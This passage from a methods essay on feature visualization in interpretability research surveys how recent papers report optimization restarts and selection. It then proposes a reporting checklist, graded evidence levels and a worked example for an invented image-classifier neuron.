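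People who knew which region each image belonged to judged the agreement by eye. They say that images for the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, can't always be told apart. For the face area, "face-like" covers eye-like patches, nose ridges and jaw outlines, which a stricter measure might put in separate groups. An easy test would be to shuffle the 35 images and ask someone who doesn't know the regions to sort them.

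### What other recent papers report

Five other papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much practice varies, though so few can't show how common each habit is.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski used five fixed seeds per feature and released their code, settings and seeds. In the captions, they describe many of the images as "selected" without giving a rule for the selection. They also ran two noise settings and reported the better one for each feature. Their comparison of channels run from the same seed is worth copying. A house-like pattern on one channel looked meaningful until they saw it on unrelated channels too, so they attributed it to the seed.

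*NeuroVolve* picked the top 50 of its 1,000 images for each person and brain region using a model that had played no part in the optimization, so the selection didn't reward images for exploiting quirks of the model they were optimized on. The researchers also checked whether the winning images for different people came from the same starting photographs, and found no more overlap than expected by chance. The top 5% can show what drives a region most, but they are weak evidence of what a typical run produces.

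In *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026) studied a network that counts bacterial colonies. They made eight images per filter, showed them all, and chose filters by position, starting with the first two in each layer. They concluded that the images gave little insight into colonies, a result that papers could easily leave out. They don't say whether the eight images came from separate restarts or from a joint optimization with a diversity term, so the variety within each set is hard to interpret.

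The remaining two papers do not report how many runs they used for their images. *SALVE* shows a single sequence in which noise turns into a golf ball, although the paper trains ten autoencoders from different seeds and reports how much the results vary. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, optimize an image for each decision of a classifier, cut six random crops from it and match the crops to text. The six crops share the optimum that run reached, so they count as one draw.

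| Paper | Runs per unit | Images shown | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladon and Bent | 5 | all, with one replaced | strongest, for the tables |
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski | 5 seeds, two noise settings | selected ones | better noise setting; otherwise no rule given |
| *NeuroVolve* | 1,000 per person | top 5 for some people | highest response in a separate model |
| Zheng and colleagues | 8 images, perhaps joint | all 8 | filters chosen by position |
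| *SALVE* | not given | 1 sequence | not given |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | not given | 1 per decision | not given |

### Standards to build on

For years, machine-learning conferences have asked for most of this information, but about model training. NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, used its 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* to request the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the criterion for choosing among settings, and summary statistics such as the variance. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. It asks for an answer of yes, no or "not applicable" to each question, with a one- or two-sentence justification, according to the instructions reprinted in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026).

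A paper can complete such lists without reporting its restarts. One NeurIPS question covers hyperparameters and the type of optimizer. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers "not applicable" because it involved no model training, though it reports standard errors. A feature visualization paper could give the same answer, even though its images depend heavily on the optimizer.

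Interpretability researchers have begun to propose their own rules. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend testing on random or complete sets of cases, reporting negative cases, and running each method on a baseline where it should find nothing. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues propose at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8. Neither set of rules specifically covers feature visualization, and the 0.8 threshold doesn't apply there because a unit with two real groups of endpoints should produce dissimilar images.

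*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, includes a checklist with a useful format. It lists each disclosure with the failure it guards against and the minimum acceptable evidence. For example, to guard against selective reporting, a paper must give the number of attempts and the selection rule. Two thirds of the 24 systems surveyed met this requirement.

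### A proposed standard

The following list is a proposal for restart-dependent results, with a reason for each item.

1. State which distribution the counts describe. A share of 63% means one thing for plain restarts and another for sampler chains or photographs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, similarly defines each result of an intervention experiment as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions.
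2. Give the starting noise, optimizer, regularizer, number of steps and seeds, and publish the images. Changing a setting can move the borders between basins, and the same seed may not reproduce the same image. If a group appears only under certain settings, say so.
3. Count the runs made, failed and dropped. Without these numbers, nobody can tell whether ten agreeing images came from ten runs or from forty. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits, sets an example by reporting that one of its seven search objectives didn't run.
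4. Fix the selection rule and the number of runs in advance. If each run has a 30% chance of looking like a recognizable object by luck, the best of ten will look like one 97% of the time. Stopping as soon as the result looks right also biases the counts. Researchers who want to watch the results and decide when to stop can use intervals designed for that, such as Asiaee's.
5. Show every endpoint, or a random sample if there are too many. Readers can then regroup the images themselves and see the typical result as well as the best one. To represent a group by one image, choose the one with the smallest average distance to the rest.
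6. Give the size of each group with a confidence interval, and the similarity measure that defines the groups. A different cutoff can change the number of groups without any change in the images.
7. Give the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share, or the upper limit if every restart agreed. Otherwise readers may take the list of groups as complete.
8. Repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. Whatever survives there comes from the architecture, the settings or the grouping method.
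9. Report the path test between groups and the prediction test on held-out photographs, or say that you ran neither. Different-looking groups may be connected, and an image that maximizes a response may be a poor guide to ordinary behaviour.
10. Match the wording to the evidence. Szokalski and Modrzejewski call several features monosemantic after comparing seeds and dataset examples, but acknowledge that individual features may still have several facets. "Looked alike across five seeds" would be safer.

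A network with random weights is an unusually good control because we know it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis without the proper statistical correction found "significant" brain activity. The paper collects cases in which interpretability methods likewise find plausible explanations in untrained networks, and argues for testing each result against such networks.

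For image optimization, *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses a simple control. It displays images for randomly chosen neurons from several trained models beside images from a vision transformer with random weights. Agreement between restarts isn't enough to show that a unit has learned anything, because sixty restarts on an untrained network could all end in the same kind of fine-grained noise and form one neat group. A better comparison is whether people who don't know which network made the images give the members of a group the same name. One random network is enough to reveal an obvious artefact, but a formal test at the 5% level needs at least 19. The trained network must beat all of them, and with 19, this would happen by chance one time in 20.

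No checklist can prove that the researchers reported everything. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) recommends declaring a set of seeds beforehand, but points out that an auditor who reruns them can confirm only those runs and can't rule out others. If the seeds follow a regular sequence, readers can at least see when one is missing. A dated public plan helps more, because it also fixes the settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* had such a plan in place before its main experiment began.

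Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A paper could satisfy all ten items and still give a wrong interpretation of its images, for instance by labelling a group "cats" when the unit responds to whiskers.

### How much each claim needs

A picture that only illustrates a method shouldn't need the same evidence as a claim about a safety-relevant unit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, sets two levels of reporting requirements. At minimum, researchers must state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation in advance. The table lists three proposed levels for reporting restarts.

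| | Illustration | Exploratory claim | Claim that a unit has one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed restarts | any number, stated | 10 | 59 or more |
| Settings and seeds | yes | yes | yes, in a plan published beforehand |
| Images | chosen freely, labelled as chosen | all | all |
| Groups and unseen share | not needed | yes | yes, with a second similarity measure |
| Searches from photographs and with a diversity term | not needed | optional | yes |
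| Random weights | not needed | one network | one network, or 19 for a formal test |
| Path test | not needed | if claiming separate modes | if there is more than one group |
| Held-out photographs | not needed | optional | yes |
| Suitable wording | "One run produced this image." | "Most restarts under these settings ended in cats." | "We searched for other meanings in these ways and found none." |

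The last column is demanding because claiming that a unit has one meaning implies that it has no others. Even if 59 restarts agree, they cover only images reachable from the starting noise, so the wider searches are essential. If the restarts form several groups, the researcher also has to show that the groups are facets of one concept or pieces of one invariance. The plan should follow *STREAM* and name a result that would count against the claim, such as a set of photographs that drive the unit but don't fit its supposed meaning.

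### A filled-in report

Here is what a report might contain for an invented unit, a neuron at one position in an image classifier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Distribution | endpoints of plain restarts |
| Settings | white noise, Adam, 2,560 steps, jitter and total variation; seeds 1 to 64 |
| Runs | 64 made; 4 dropped because their response was below the 99th percentile for photographs |
| Selection | none; all 64 images published |
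| Groups | cat faces 38, car fronts 15, grid textures 4, single images 3 |
| Shares of the 60 | 63% (95% interval 51–74%), 25% (16–37%), 7% (3–16%) |
| Unseen share | 3/60, or about 5% |
| Random weights | 60 restarts gave only noise, in one group |
| Path test | no path from cats to cars kept 80% of the weaker response, among images one generator can make |
| Held-out photographs | 200, of which 100 drive the neuron |
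| Predicted from the cat images | 52 of the 100 that drive it, 8 of the 100 that don't |
| Predicted from the car images | 27 and 6 |
| Predicted from the textures | 3 and 4 |

The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard approximation for proportions. The estimate of the unseen share is based on three single images, so the true figure could easily be twice as high.

A weak conclusion would be:

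> The neuron is a cat detector with a secondary response to cars, in a ratio of about five to two.

The ratio of 38 to 15 describes the restarts, not the neuron's responses to cats and cars. The sentence also leaves out the textures and the single images. "Cat detector" suggests that the neuron's main function is known, but 18 of the photographs that activate it matched none of the three groups.

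A sound conclusion would be longer:

> Under these settings, 63% of completed restarts (95% interval 51–74%) ended in cat faces and 25% (16–37%) in car fronts. A further restart has roughly a 5% chance of ending in a kind of image we haven't seen. The cat and car images both helped people predict which new photographs drive the neuron, but the textures didn't. We found no path between cats and cars that kept the response high, but we could search only the images our generator can make. The groups don't account for 18 of the 100 photographs that drive the neuron, so it probably responds to other things as well. We haven't tested whether cats and cars activate it through separate pathways.

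The 5% and the 18 photographs don't conflict, because the 5% covers only further restarts of the same kind.

### The cost

The obvious objection to running more restarts is computing time. Bladon and Bent used one consumer graphics card and say their budget limited them to five restarts per region, which they acknowledge is few for formal statistics. Running 59 restarts for each of the seven regions would have taken about 12 times as many runs.

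Researchers can meet much of this standard without any extra optimization. They can list the settings, count the failed runs, state the selection rule and publish the images. A researcher who can run only five restarts can still report them well and avoid making a claim that needs 59 restarts.

Extra restarts also take less compute in some studies than in others. Szokalski and Modrzejewski needed about a minute per feature on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, and roughly 12 hours on eight of them for the whole study. If that minute covers a single image, then 60 restarts for each of four features, at three stages of the image-generation process, would take 12 hours on one card. That is an eighth of the study's total compute, not counting the time to generate the starting images. *Explanation Multiplicity* similarly reports that, for circuits, measuring how far a result can be trusted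 takes little compute compared with the search that produced it.

One set of random-weight runs can serve as the baseline for all units of the same kind in the same layer, because in an untrained network those units differ only by chance. The work in tests with people is harder to reduce, so it makes sense to reserve them for units that an argument depends on.

A study of many units can therefore run ten restarts for every unit, then 59 more for the few that matter. The final counts should use only the 59 new runs. If a unit was chosen for the extra restarts because its first ten images happened to agree, including those ten would make it look more uniform than it is.
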